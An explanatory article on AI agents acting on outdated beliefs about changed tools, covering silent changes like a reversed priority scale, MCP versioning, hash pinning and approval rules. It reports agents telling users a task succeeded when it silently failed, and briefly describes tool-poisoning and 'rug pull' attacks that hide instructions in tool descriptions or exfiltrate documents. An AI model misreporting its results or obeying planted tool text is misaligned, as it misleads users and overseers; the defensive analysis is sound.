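# Agents acting on outdated beliefs about what their tools do

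## How an agent comes to hold an outdated belief about a tool

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that do things like create a calendar event or run a command on a computer. The model itself only produces text, so the agent can change things in the world only by calling a tool. It chooses tools and fills in their arguments based on what it believes the tools do.

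Tools can change while keeping their names. A developer might rename an argument, reverse a scale, or change a duration's unit from minutes to seconds. Sometimes the old call then fails with an error, which the agent can react to. In a silent change, the service accepts the old call and returns its usual reply, but does something the agent didn't intend. An agent that keeps making the old call has an outdated belief, which is an expectation about the tool that was correct for an earlier version but is wrong for the current one. "Belief" here refers to an expectation that shows in the agent's calls and implies nothing about what happens inside the model.

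Engineers and researchers agree on how an agent's belief about a tool becomes outdated, but disagree about where to catch the mismatch. Some would have the tool's publisher write every change into the tool's definition, and some would revoke a tool's approval when it changes. Others put more trust in tests of the tool's behavior, or in checks by the agent itself.

### From definition to call

Before the model processes a user's request, the program that runs the model (the client) places a definition of each available tool in its context. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description of the tool's purpose, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the permitted arguments and their types. A calendar tool might be named `calendar_create_event` and have a schema that lists a title, start time, duration in minutes and list of guests.

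A user asks for a one-hour meeting with two colleagues. The model writes a structured text with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The client recognizes this text as a call and passes it to the program behind the tool. The program runs and returns text, which the client adds to the context. Based on the returned text, the model either makes another call or tells the user that the meeting is in the calendar.

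The model never sees the program that did the work. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call this a visibility gap. The model plans with the tool's definition alone and assumes that it accurately summarizes the code. The name and schema fix the form of a call, but the model depends mostly on the description for the tool's semantics, which include how the program reads the arguments, what it returns and what it changes in the world. For example, a schema can guarantee that a priority is a whole number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 means urgent.

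Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible client request a list of the tools a server offers. The server may belong to another company, whose developers can replace the code behind a tool at any time. Shi and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in way to verify that a tool's description is accurate, complete and up to date.

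The protocol has a way to notify clients of some tool changes. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents whose tools change, cites the June 2025 version of the specification. Under that version, a server can replace its tool definitions in the middle of a session and send the client a message named `notifications/tools/list_changed`, and the client can then fetch the list again. The message only concerns the list of definitions, so a server whose code has changed while its definitions stayed the same has no new list to announce. The message also doesn't correct any notes the agent made about the tool earlier.

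### Three sources of belief

An agent's expectations about a tool come from the model's training data, the definition in its context, and its own record of earlier use, and each of these sources goes out of date in a different way.

A model's knowledge of well-known software goes up only to the date its training data end. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on code generation in which models call functions that a library's developers have since deprecated, and have trouble writing code for a particular version of a library even when the request names the version. Training also gives a model default assumptions about unfamiliar tools. These can be wrong even if the tool has never changed, because software conventions conflict. For example, day 0 of the week is Monday in Python's `date.weekday()` and Sunday in JavaScript's `Date.getDay()`. Xu and colleagues tested agents on a service whose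 documentation didn't explain how months were numbered. Agents new to the service succeeded in every run when January was month 1, but in 40 percent of runs when January was month 0. Such a default is strictly an outdated belief only if the tool once matched it.

The tool definition in an agent's context can be outdated even though the client fetched it directly from the server, because the tool may change during a long session. Even a newly fetched definition can lag behind the code. Shi and colleagues name stale documentation and feature drift among the ordinary causes of mismatch between the two. Developers extend or alter what a function does without updating its description, so an agent that rereads the definition will still expect the old behavior.

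The agent's simplest record of earlier use is the conversation so far, which contains its earlier calls and the replies. Agents also write notes to memory files that the client loads into later sessions, retrieve entries from a store of past tasks, and save scripts as reusable "skills", so that they don't have to work out the same call twice. These records are often the best evidence an agent has, because they come from calls that worked and may hold facts that no documentation contains. But a note that a tool takes `attendees` stays in the memory file after the service has renamed the field to `guests`, and nothing in the file shows that the note is out of date. Old usage is even more likely to persist in a saved script, because the agent can run the script without writing the call again.

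The sources can also contradict each other, and an agent does not always follow the most current one. Xu and colleagues found agents repeating a call from an earlier task even though the definition in front of them listed a different field.

### Three kinds of change

What an agent could have done about a change to a tool depends on where the change is visible. Some changes appear in the tool definition. Others appear only in the documentation, the longer reference text that an agent has to look up. The rest appear in nothing the publisher releases, so an agent can detect them only from the tool's behavior. The services that Xu and colleagues built for their experiments include examples of all three.

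| What changes | One version | Other version | Where an agent could read of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a field | `attendees` | `guests` | Tool definition |
| Structure | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` | Tool definition |
| Permitted values | urgent to low | p0 to p3 | Tool definition |
| Direction of a priority scale | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | Documentation, if it explains the numbers |
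| Numbering of weekdays | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | Documentation, if it explains the numbers |
| Numbering of months | 1 is January | 0 is January | Nowhere: the documentation gives only the range |
| Unit of a duration | minutes | seconds | Nowhere: the documentation does not name the unit |

Whether a change shows in the tool's definition, only in its documentation, or nowhere depends as much on what the publisher writes down as on the code. The renamed field shows in the definition only because the schema lists its fields. In another version of the same test, the schema accepted any fields and referred the agent to the service's reference for their names, so the same renaming showed only in the documentation. Likewise, a reversed priority scale shows in the documentation if the publisher explains there which end is the highest priority, but it shows nowhere if the documentation gives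 only "an integer from 1 to 4".

Even when a tool's definition shows a change, a call written for the old version can go through without an error. In the calendar example, the service ignores fields it does not recognize. An agent that still writes `attendees` after the field is renamed gets the normal acknowledgement, but the calendar stores a meeting with no participants. The updated definition therefore helps only an agent that reads it and acts on the change. If the service rejected unknown fields, the agent would have received an error.

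### A priority scale turned upside down

The reversed scale is the clearest case because the old call is still well formed. Suppose a task service offers a tool for setting priorities. Its schema requires an integer from 1 to 4, and its description reads "Priority level." In the version running on Monday, 1 is the highest priority. A user asks the agent to give a task the highest priority. The agent looks up the scale and sends a 1. The service stores the task as "Highest", so the agent's record now contains a call that worked.

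On Tuesday the developers release a version in which 4 is the highest priority and 1 the lowest. The schema still requires an integer from 1 to 4, and the description still reads "Priority level."

On Wednesday the user makes the same request for another task, and the agent sends a 1 again. The number is in the permitted range, so it passes any schema check. The service stores the priority as "Low" and returns the same reply it gives to every correct request, which does not state the priority in words. The agent sees an acknowledgement and no error, and tells the user that the task now has the highest priority. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, nearly every failure of this sort ended with a false report of success.

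The client delivered the call intact, and the service handled the 1 as its current version should. The error is a mismatch between what the agent expected and what the running version does, and it becomes visible only when somebody compares the stored task with the request. A second call to read the task back would return "Low". Without that call, the user has a written assurance that the task is at the top of the list when it is at the bottom, and may find out when a deadline passes.

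Reversing a priority scale that runs from 1 to 4 turns each priority *p* into 5 − *p*, so 1 and 4 trade places, 2 and 3 trade places, and every number on the scale changes meaning. A new weekday numbering moves a review by one day, which a user might overlook for weeks. A switch from minutes to seconds makes a half-hour meeting thirty seconds long, which somebody will probably notice.

Todoist, a to-do list application, numbers task priorities in both directions. In its API reference, the command that adds a task through the "sync" endpoint takes a priority from 1 to 4, where 4 is very urgent. According to a note there, 1 is the most urgent in the app itself, and Todoist's help page for users also lists 4 as the least important. Elsewhere in the same reference, the endpoints that create and update a task take a priority from 1 to 4, "where 1 is highest".

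Independent developers who wrapped Todoist in MCP servers also chose different priority scales. One server has users enter 1 for the highest priority, then subtracts that number from 5 before passing it on. Its developer expl
ained in a comment in *priority-mapper.ts*, which the Glama directory has copied, that Todoist's interface treats 4 as highest. The other server, described on PyPI's *todoist-mcp-server* page, has users enter 1 for low and 4 for urgent.

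These disagreements between texts and between products are ongoing, and they are not evidence that Todoist ever reversed its scale. They do show how easily the Wednesday call can happen. If a user replaces one of these servers with the other, an agent that relies on its old notes will invert every priority it sets, even though neither developer has changed their server.

### Older than AI

Programmers knew this problem well before language models. Hyrum's law, named after the Google software engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that when an interface has many users, someone will eventually rely on anything the system observably does, whether or not it is documented. Suppose a search function happens to return the newest files first, but its documentation doesn't specify an order. Its developers then move to a faster database, and the order becomes arbitrary. They haven't changed any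 documented behavior, but any program that took the first result for the latest file now picks the wrong one.

The law explains why even a careful publisher can change a tool's behavior without announcing it. The publisher can announce a change to behavior it promised, but it does not know which unpromised behavior callers have come to rely on. Agents that learn from use readily come to rely on such behavior, because a record of past calls contains only observed behavior, with nothing to mark which parts the publisher guarantees.

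The costliest well-known example of a signal with two meanings comes from stock trading. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its system mistakenly sent orders for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

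Knight's order router, SMARS, took in a customer's "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent order was filled. An old function in the router, Power Peg, also worked this way. A counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

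In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to start on August 1. The code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. "Yes" would now mean the new program. Knight installed the code in stages from July 27, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

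When trading opened, seven servers read the flag in its new sense and handled their orders correctly. The eighth read it in the old sense and started Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders after the exchanges had filled the parent order. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had not meant to sell. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

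The parallel with agents is close, but at Knight the sender used the new meaning and one receiver kept the old, whereas an agent with an outdated belief uses the old meaning with a receiver that has changed. In both cases the message is valid under either meaning, and the receiver acts on it without raising an error. The eighth server also shows that "the version now running" may be several versions, since a service with many machines can run old and new code under one name. A correct result from one machine is therefore weak evidence about the next.

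Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automated e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, for early-morning trading, had triggered them, but the cause was the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls on the router's output, such as comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Staff could make that comparison from order records without knowing what the flag did.

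### Neighboring problems

Much of the security research on MCP concerns tool poisoning, an attack in which somebody writes a tool's description to steer the model, for instance by hiding instructions in it. This attack can work even if the tool never changes, whereas an outdated belief can arise without an attacker or suspicious wording. Shi and colleagues draw a similar line between tool poisoning and the mismatches they study between tools' descriptions and behavior, though they add that a dishonest publisher can create a mismatch on purpose. Their category is also broader than outdated beliefs. They describe a weather tool that, besides answering the query, saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service, none of which its description mentions. If the tool has done so since its first release, the agent's belief about it was never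 correct, and comparing the tool with its earlier versions would not reveal the error.

When a tool times out or rejects a call, the agent can see that something went wrong and can retry, look up the current usage or tell the user. The publisher can also repair the broken tool. After a deliberate silent change, however, the publisher usually has nothing to repair, because the tool does what its developers now want, and the caller has to adapt. Developers can also change a tool's behavior by accident. They would call that a bug and fix it, but an agent that gets the usual acknowledgement cannot tell an accidental change from an intended one.

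## The view that a tool's published definition should carry every change

The developers who reversed the priority scale on Tuesday knew about the change, but the agent that called their tool on Wednesday did not. People who hold the publisher responsible argue that it has this information and already sends its tool definition to every model that uses the tool. The developers could have informed all of them at once by adding "4 is the highest priority" to the description. Without that line, each caller has to discover the change separately, probably by making a mistake.

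Lane (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*. "A tool description is not documentation. It is input," Lane writes. Lane therefore argues that publishers should treat the description as part of the contract and announce a new description as they would a new schema.

Lane was answering a reader who thought agents might make breaking changes less of a problem, since a caller that can reason may adapt to a changed tool as a person adapts to a redesigned screen. Lane agrees that an agent will cope with a field renamed from `qty` to `quantity`, which would break a hand-written program, but argues that agents cope worse than people with changes in meaning, price or usage limits. A person who runs into such a change files a complaint, while an agent retries or quietly stops delivering a result that somebody depends on.

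Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, reaches a similar position from experience with companies' internal tools. A team releases a better version of a tool but leaves the old one running so that nothing breaks. Agents keep calling the old version, which still returns answers, but slightly wrong ones. Nobody has recorded who owns it or when it should be retired. Nwodo calls this the most common failure in long-running MCP installations, but gives no count, and wants every tool to have an owner, a version and a published end date.

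### What each measure exposes

Semantic versioning gives every release three numbers. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Policy* for its TypeScript development kit, developers raise the first number for a breaking change, the second for a compatible new feature and the third for a compatible bug fix. New behavior counts as breaking if it violates a documented contract. The Tuesday release does not count as breaking under this rule, because the description "Priority level" never specified a direction.

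In the conference talk *MCP Schema Evolution*, Sardana (2026) proposes a version field for each tool. A publisher would have to raise the major number after renaming or removing a parameter, changing a type, adding a required field, narrowing the permitted values or restructuring the response. These are all changes of form, and the list does not include changes of meaning, such as a reversed scale. A version number signals a change of meaning only if a developer has already recognized it as breaking, and even then the caller cannot learn from the number what is different.

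The version number may also never reach the model. One objection, from an essay on tianpan.co (2026), is that the client and server can agree on a version between themselves, but the model chooses tools by their names and descriptions.

When new behavior gets a new tool name, the model does see the change. If the developers had left `set_priority` alone and added `set_priority_v2`, the agent's old notes would have stayed correct while the old tool ran and would have led to an error once it was removed. API Evangelist's *How do I version an MCP server without breaking agents?* (2026) advises publishers to treat tool names as permanent and never to reuse one for different behavior.

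The drawback of renaming a tool is that models go on using the old name. The essay on tianpan.co describes an agent that was still getting errors on about 3 percent of its calls six weeks after `get_user_email` became `lookup_contact`, because it kept trying the old name. The recommended fix is an alias that forwards calls from the old name to the new tool until the logs contain hardly any calls to the old name. Forwarding is enough when only the name has changed. If the priority scale has been reversed, the alias would also have to convert each priority to the new scale, since forwarding alone would cause the error that the new name was meant to prevent.

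Named values prevent the same number from meaning different things in different versions of a tool. If the schema permits only "urgent", "high", "normal" and "low", the developers can renumber their database without changing what "urgent" means. An agent that sends a 1 from its old notes gets an error. Weekday names and a field called `duration_minutes` prevent the other numerical misunderstandings in the calendar example. But a name only protects the meaning of an argument. If "urgent" tasks start sending a text message to the whole team, the word in the schema won't reflect that change.

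Rejecting unknown fields catches the renamed `attendees` field, but JSON Schema, the notation that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses, accepts extra fields unless the publisher sets `additionalProperties` to false. The MCP specification recommends that setting for tools without arguments. Under the same specification, servers report invalid input in the tool's result, where the model can read the error and correct its call. A 1 on the reversed scale is still valid input, so validation does not catch it.

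Change notices add nothing to a definition. They help only if the publisher has written the change into it and the client is listening.

### What MCP provides for tool changes

Under the current revision of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, clients now receive these notices by opening a single `subscriptions/listen` stream and choosing the kinds they want, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. A server that supports tool notices "should" send one when its tool list changes, which in a specification is a recommendation, not a requirement. A server can also state how long its tool list stays fresh. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the client may reuse its copy for five minutes unless a notice arrives sooner.

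*RFC 001*, published in March 2026 by MCProspero, an operator of MCP tools, reported that most clients ignored notices that tool definitions had changed. MCProspero's developers instead made their server detect when a client has old definitions and add a message for the model to the tool's ordinary reply. If the change is only new instructions, the model updates itself. After a breaking change, the message tells the model to stop and ask the user to reconnect. The message reaches the model without the client's help, but it works only if the model follows it.

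The Model Context Protocol specification has no field for a tool's version. Besides the name, description and schema, a tool's definition can include optional items such as a display title, an output schema and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behavior. A publisher who wants to give the model the version has to put it in the name or the description, and the specification gives `DATA_EXPORT_v2` as an example of a valid name.

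Servers, one level above tools, do have versions. The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Published MCP Servers* requires anyone who lists a server in the official registry to give each release a unique version that nobody can change afterwards. Lane examined the whole registry, which held 66,954 releases of 20,359 servers, and found that 96.9 percent of the version strings followed the semantic format. This shows that developers will follow a convention when they have one, but not that they raise the right number when a tool's meaning changes, and 59.5 percent of the servers had only one release. A publisher can mark a whole server as deprecated, meaning due for removal, but cannot do the same for an individual tool.

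The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a strict deprecation policy, which requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal and a documented way to migrate. The policy covers only features of the specification, so it does not bind the publishers of tools. Lane still uses it as an argument, because the people who wrote MCP could have trusted models to adapt to a changing protocol but chose to give a year's notice.

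Proposals to extend this discipline to tools have made little progress. SEP-1766 would have servers publish a digest for every tool, a short fingerprint that clients could use to detect changes and pin versions. It was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record by developers who decided to build it without waiting. By late October, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) index of accepted and final proposals included neither SEP-1766 nor any other scheme for tool versions. The July revision also complicates Sardana's plan, in which client and server agree on a tool version when they connect, because MCP no longer has an opening handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client would have to name the version in each request.

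Some developers have added tool versions on their own. GitLab added a version field to its tool list and planned, in *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools*, to support the current version and the one before. FastMCP, a framework for building servers, lets a publisher keep several versions of a tool under one name. A client can request a particular version and otherwise gets the highest. That default is convenient for new callers, but it means that adding version 2.0 changes what an old, unversioned call does.

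The data supplier EDITED shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a change. EDITED's *Versioning & breaking changes* promises 30 days' notice of breaking changes and gives customers a fingerprint of its tool catalogue to check against. EDITED computes the fingerprint from names and schemas but excludes descriptions, so that better wording does not trigger alerts that customers would learn to ignore. EDITED also lists improved descriptions as non-breaking, though Lane would call many of those edits breaking. If a supplier using this method corrected a description from "1 is highest" to "4 is highest", the fingerprint would not change, even though the edit was important.

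### Writing the description from the code

All of these measures depend on a developer remembering to update a text. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the description from the tool's code instead. They wanted to prevent tool poisoning, but a publisher who ran the same program at every release would also replace stale descriptions.

The program first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, then collects all the code reachable from it. A model then removes branches that no real call can trigger. In one Excel server, the function behind `create_chart` has a `style` option that the tool never uses. When given the unpruned code, even a strong model wrote that users could customize the chart's style.

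The program deletes the programmers' comments, along with promotional words in the names of variables and functions, so that a publisher cannot advertise through them. A model then writes a summary, a list of functions and a schema from what remains. In the last stage, the program turns each checkable statement in the draft into a small task, an agent carries it out with the real tool, and another model judges from the log whether the statement was true. In one draft, the model wrote that `apply_formula` adds a missing equals sign. The test run ended in an error, and the final description includes an instruction for callers to supply the sign themselves.

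Ye and colleagues tried the method on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, with four tasks per tool. An agent completed 175 of the 208 tasks with the developers' own descriptions. With the generated descriptions, it completed an average of 182.5, and between 179 and 187 depending on which of four models wrote them. At most two tasks succeeded only with the developers' descriptions. The cheapest commercial model needed about 26 seconds and 1.3 cents per tool.

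An improvement of 3.6 percentage points is small, and half the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have favored them. Many of the original descriptions also had very little detail, and seven of the 52 tools had no explanation of their arguments. Some of the gain therefore probably came from making descriptions longer rather than correcting them. But a publisher may only need the generated text to do no worse than the original, because they can then easily rewrite a description whenever the code changes.

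The method needs the source code, so Ye and colleagues exclude remote tools. A customer of a hosted service cannot use it, though the publisher can. The method could also miss the reversed scale if the MCP server merely passes the number to another service, because the code that gives the number its meaning is elsewhere. In that case, only the test runs could reveal the scale's direction, and only if some reply showed the priority in words.

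### When the definition changes and the tool does not

Even if publishers put every change into the definition, agents would still have to write correct calls from the new text. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested part of this in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They took 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, a benchmark of conversations that spread the details for a tool call over several turns, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which covers single calls to many different tools. They then added outdated examples with old field names to the tool descriptions, renamed parameters in the schemas, and put extra tools with overlapping descriptions on the list.

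Their remedy, SchemaShield-Lite, is a layer between the model and the tool. A validator checks each call against the current definition to confirm that the tool exists, the required fields are present, and the arguments have the right structure. When a call fails, the model receives the task, the current definition, its faulty call and the errors, and may correct the call once. If the call named no tool, the model must first pick one from the list of tools.

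With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, the layer raised accuracy on the altered definitions from 71.7 to 81.3 percent on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0 to 80.5 percent on BFCL. In separate runs, simply asking the model again raised accuracy by no more than two points. To isolate the effect of the alterations, Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked at the tasks the model had solved with the original definitions. With the altered definitions, it failed 22 of these tasks on DICE-BENCH and 45 on BFCL. The validator flagged 20 of the DICE-BENCH failures and all of the BFCL failures, and the repair step fixed 19 and 33 of them, respectively.

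The extra tools caused most of the drop on DICE-BENCH, lowering scores by 4.7 points on their own. The outdated examples lowered scores by 1.3 points and the renamed parameters by 0.7, which fits Lane's remark that a change from `qty` to `quantity` has little effect on agents.

These numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants changes in the definition, but they have little bearing on silent changes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues deliberately kept the tool semantics fixed. Every altered tool still did what it had done before, so the errors were usually in the form of the call, which a validator checks. The 1 on the reversed scale would pass validation. The model also began each task with no record of earlier calls, so it had no old habit to overcome apart from the planted examples. The study supports rejecting calls that don't fit the schema. If a change shows in the form of a call, checking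 for it takes little work, and a model that gets a precise error message can usually repair the call.

### A definition is only a claim

The main objection to relying on publishers is that nothing forces a definition to match the code behind it. The Monday and Tuesday versions of the task service had identical definitions but behaved differently. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. MCProspero cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13 percent had significant mismatches between description and code.

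Supporters can reply that the two versions look identical only because the publisher left something out. "Priority level" is too vague to be false. Once the publisher has written "1 is the highest priority", a service that does the opposite has a defect that testers can look for and customers can complain about. The specific wording is therefore useful even before anyone has verified it, because it establishes what to test.

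They can also point out that a publisher can generate a tool's description from its code instead of writing it from memory. Ye and colleagues took one tool from each of their 12 servers, made worse copies of it, generated descriptions for both and let an agent choose between the original and a copy. If the descriptions had been indistinguishable, the agent would have picked the copy about half the time. It picked the copy 19 percent of the time when the copy lacked one function, about 14 percent when it lacked two, and 42 percent when it lacked only its security checks. In the last case, either the descriptions barely showed the difference or the difference barely affected the agent's choice. Descriptions generated from code can therefore distinguish similar tools, but a missing function shows up much better than a missing safeguard. A reversed scale may be closer to a missing safeguard,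 because it is a small edit inside a function that otherwise works as before.

The reply does not cover changes that the publisher hasn't noticed, such as a bug or a change to a sort order that nobody had promised to keep. Lane accepts this and tells publishers to test their tools' behavior as well, because comparing schemas cannot reveal a change in meaning.

The view also assumes that publishers are willing to put every change in the definition. Only about 1.5 percent of the servers in Lane's count had ever used the registry's deprecation status, and of 369 code repositories for companies' own MCP servers, one mentioned an end date in its introductory file. Customers have begun to make up for this themselves. Cloudflare now lets administrators rename and redescribe tools on other people's servers, which Lane takes as proof that the wording matters. This feature also means that the description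 a model reads may come from neither the tool's developers nor its code.

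## The view that approval should lapse when a tool's definition changes

Every tool definition passes through the client on its way to the model, so the client can protect its user even from a careless or dishonest publisher. Some clients ask the user to approve a tool before the agent may call it. People who want the safeguard in the client argue that this approval covers only the tool as it was defined at the time. If the server later lists something different under the same name, they argue, the client should block it until the user decides again.

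The advice to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes goes back at least to April 2025, when the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*. It warned of "rug pulls", in which a malicious server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes an approved "Daily Wallpaper" tool that later also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The tool keeps the label "v1.0" so that the client won't ask for approval again.

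Under MCP, the user in effect approves only a tool's name, but other software already works the way these critics want. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that package managers trust a name only together with a hash of the package's contents, and that phones prompt the user again when an app's update declares new capabilities.

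### Pinning a tool by its hash

FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting* describes how to detect changes to a tool's definition. A developer first chooses which parts of the definition to protect, such as the tool's name, version and schema. A program writes these parts out as text, with the fields in alphabetical order and no optional spaces, so that the same definition always produces the same text. It then computes the tool's hash by applying SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into a number of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different hash.

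The client stores a hash of the tool's definition when the user approves the tool. Each time it fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again and compares the two. If they differ, it blocks the tool and asks the user to approve it again. A hash cannot show what changed, so the client must also keep the old definition to show the user the difference.

A client detects changes only in the fields it hashes. A hash of names and schemas alone, like the one EDITED offers its customers, misses a rewritten description, and a hash of the description alone misses a renamed schema field. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, hashes the description, schema and title, according to source code that Socket displays. Each application has to store the hashes and decide how to handle a mismatch.

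An unchanged hash proves that the protected text is the text the user approved, but it proves nothing about the program that runs when the agent calls the tool. The Monday and Tuesday versions of the task service have the same hash because their definitions are identical.

### What clients do now

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, surveyed eight MCP clients, development kits and scanners. They built a server whose `read_file` tool loses a usage restriction and gains a `webhookUrl` argument mid-session, while its name and description stay the same. They ran four of the products against this server and relied on source code or documentation for the others. They could not determine what Cursor and Claude Desktop do, but none of the other six products prompted for new approval. VS Code, for example, ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the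 change. The scanner mcp-scan hashed only descriptions and gave no warning.

ChatGPT, which was not in the survey, does have an approval step for companies' own MCP connections. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools that an administrator approved. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. Changes to existing tools appear as a comparison of old and new, and new tools start switched off. Public plugins follow a similar rule. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, found that a small edit to one description did not take effect in ChatGPT, and learned from a forum reply that even this edit needed a new review.

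A frozen snapshot can cause an outdated belief because it preserves the tool's definition while the server's code can still change. Suppose the task service reverses its priority scale and correctly updates its description. The model would keep reading "1 is the highest priority" until an administrator published the update. OpenAI warns that calls can fail when a tool no longer matches its snapshot, but these calls would succeed with the wrong priority. OpenAI also does not notify administrators when an app needs review. A client that blocks the changed tool instead avoids the wrong priority but also stops the work.

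Approval also does not correct the agent's notes. A user may read and approve the new description while the agent's memory file still lists 1 as the highest priority. The agent then has permission to call the tool but may still call it incorrectly.

### When an update gives the agent more authority

Pinning can require a new decision after any edit, even a spelling correction. Ameur and colleagues propose a narrower rule, called SchemaCaps, under which an approval lapses only if the new schema might let the agent do something the old one did not.

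Their main example is an update to Desktop Commander, an MCP server whose `execute_command` tool runs commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` field, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still works, but a user may have approved the tool together with a rule about permitted commands that assumed one interpreter. Once the agent can choose the interpreter, that rule no longer determines what may run.

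Let [S] be the set of calls that the old schema S accepts, and [S′] the set that the new schema S′ accepts. The update is backward compatible if [S] ⊆ [S′], meaning the new schema accepts every call the old one did. The Desktop Commander update meets this condition.

Whether the update gives the agent more authority is a separate matter. An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how a command runs. `shell` carries authority, while a limit on the number of search results does not. Let K be the set of arguments that carry authority, and let π_K[S] be all the combinations of values that accepted calls can give them. The approval survives if

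π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

The approval carries over only if the new schema allows no combination of authority-bearing values that the old schema ruled out. An omitted argument counts as having its declared default or, if it has none, the special value ⊥, which means that the server decides. In version 0.1.34, ⊥ was the only possible value of `shell`, but version 0.1.35 allows any text, so the approval lapses.

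K also includes any unlisted fields that the schema accepts. Otherwise a server could start accepting unknown fields in one release and start using one of them in the next.

An update can break old calls, expand what the agent can do, do both or do neither. If the task service extends its priority scale from 1–4 to 1–5, every old call remains valid, but the agent can send a new value. If the service cuts the scale to 1–3, old calls with a 4 fail, but the agent can do nothing new, so the approval stands. A new required field can do both, because old calls fail without it and the agent can now set its value.

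The client applies the rule whenever a server lists a changed tool. It suspends the tool if the server's identity has changed, or if the server no longer marks the tool as read-only or now marks it as destructive. If only the description or title has changed, the approval stands. Otherwise the client checks the tool's arguments. It suspends the tool if it finds an argument that the old schema would have rejected, a changed default, or a required argument that has become optional. For the remaining arguments, it suspends the tool unless a program can verify that the old schema permitted every value the new one permits. A suspended tool disappears from the model's list until the user approves the new version or sets tighter limits on it.

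By default, the client treats every argument as carrying authority. Its operator can list harmless arguments, but the server cannot, so a malicious publisher gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument an innocent name. This caution leads to unnecessary questions. In a test with 600 artificial changes, the rule suspended the tool after 123 of the 270 changes that did not widen authority. It also caught all 330 changes that did widen authority, 27 of which an earlier version of the rule had missed.

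SchemaCaps detects changes that give a tool new authority, but not changes in meaning. If the developers reverse the priority scale and rewrite the description to match, the schema is unchanged and the approval stands. A client that pins descriptions would ask the user to approve the tool again.

### The number of questions under each rule

Ameur and colleagues tested the rules on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared successive releases and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema had changed. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of the 580 widened something.

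Far fewer of the compatible changes clearly involved authority in the everyday sense. A program that relies on argument names flagged 84. The researchers confirmed 66 by hand and found 10 that the program had missed, for a total of at least 76. Two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 flagged changes, and none came from the official reference servers. The study therefore shows that ordinary updates sometimes widen an agent's authority, but not how often this happens on a typical server.

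| Rule for ending an approval | New approvals required | Compatible widenings that pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition, including the description | 2,004 | 0 of 412 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 of 412 |
| SchemaCaps, with every argument treated as carrying authority | 645 | 0 of 412 |
| Only changes that break old calls | 617 | 412 of 412 |

SchemaCaps stops all 412 widenings with only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule, which stops none of them. Pinning the full definition requires about three times as many questions as SchemaCaps, and 807 of them concern only a description or a title. Most of these are probably a nuisance to someone worried about authority, but they matter to someone worried about outdated beliefs because they are the most likely to reveal a change of meaning. SchemaCaps requires fewer questions partly because it ignores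 the text the model depends on most.

### Approval fatigue

More approval requests do not necessarily protect users better, because people can stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

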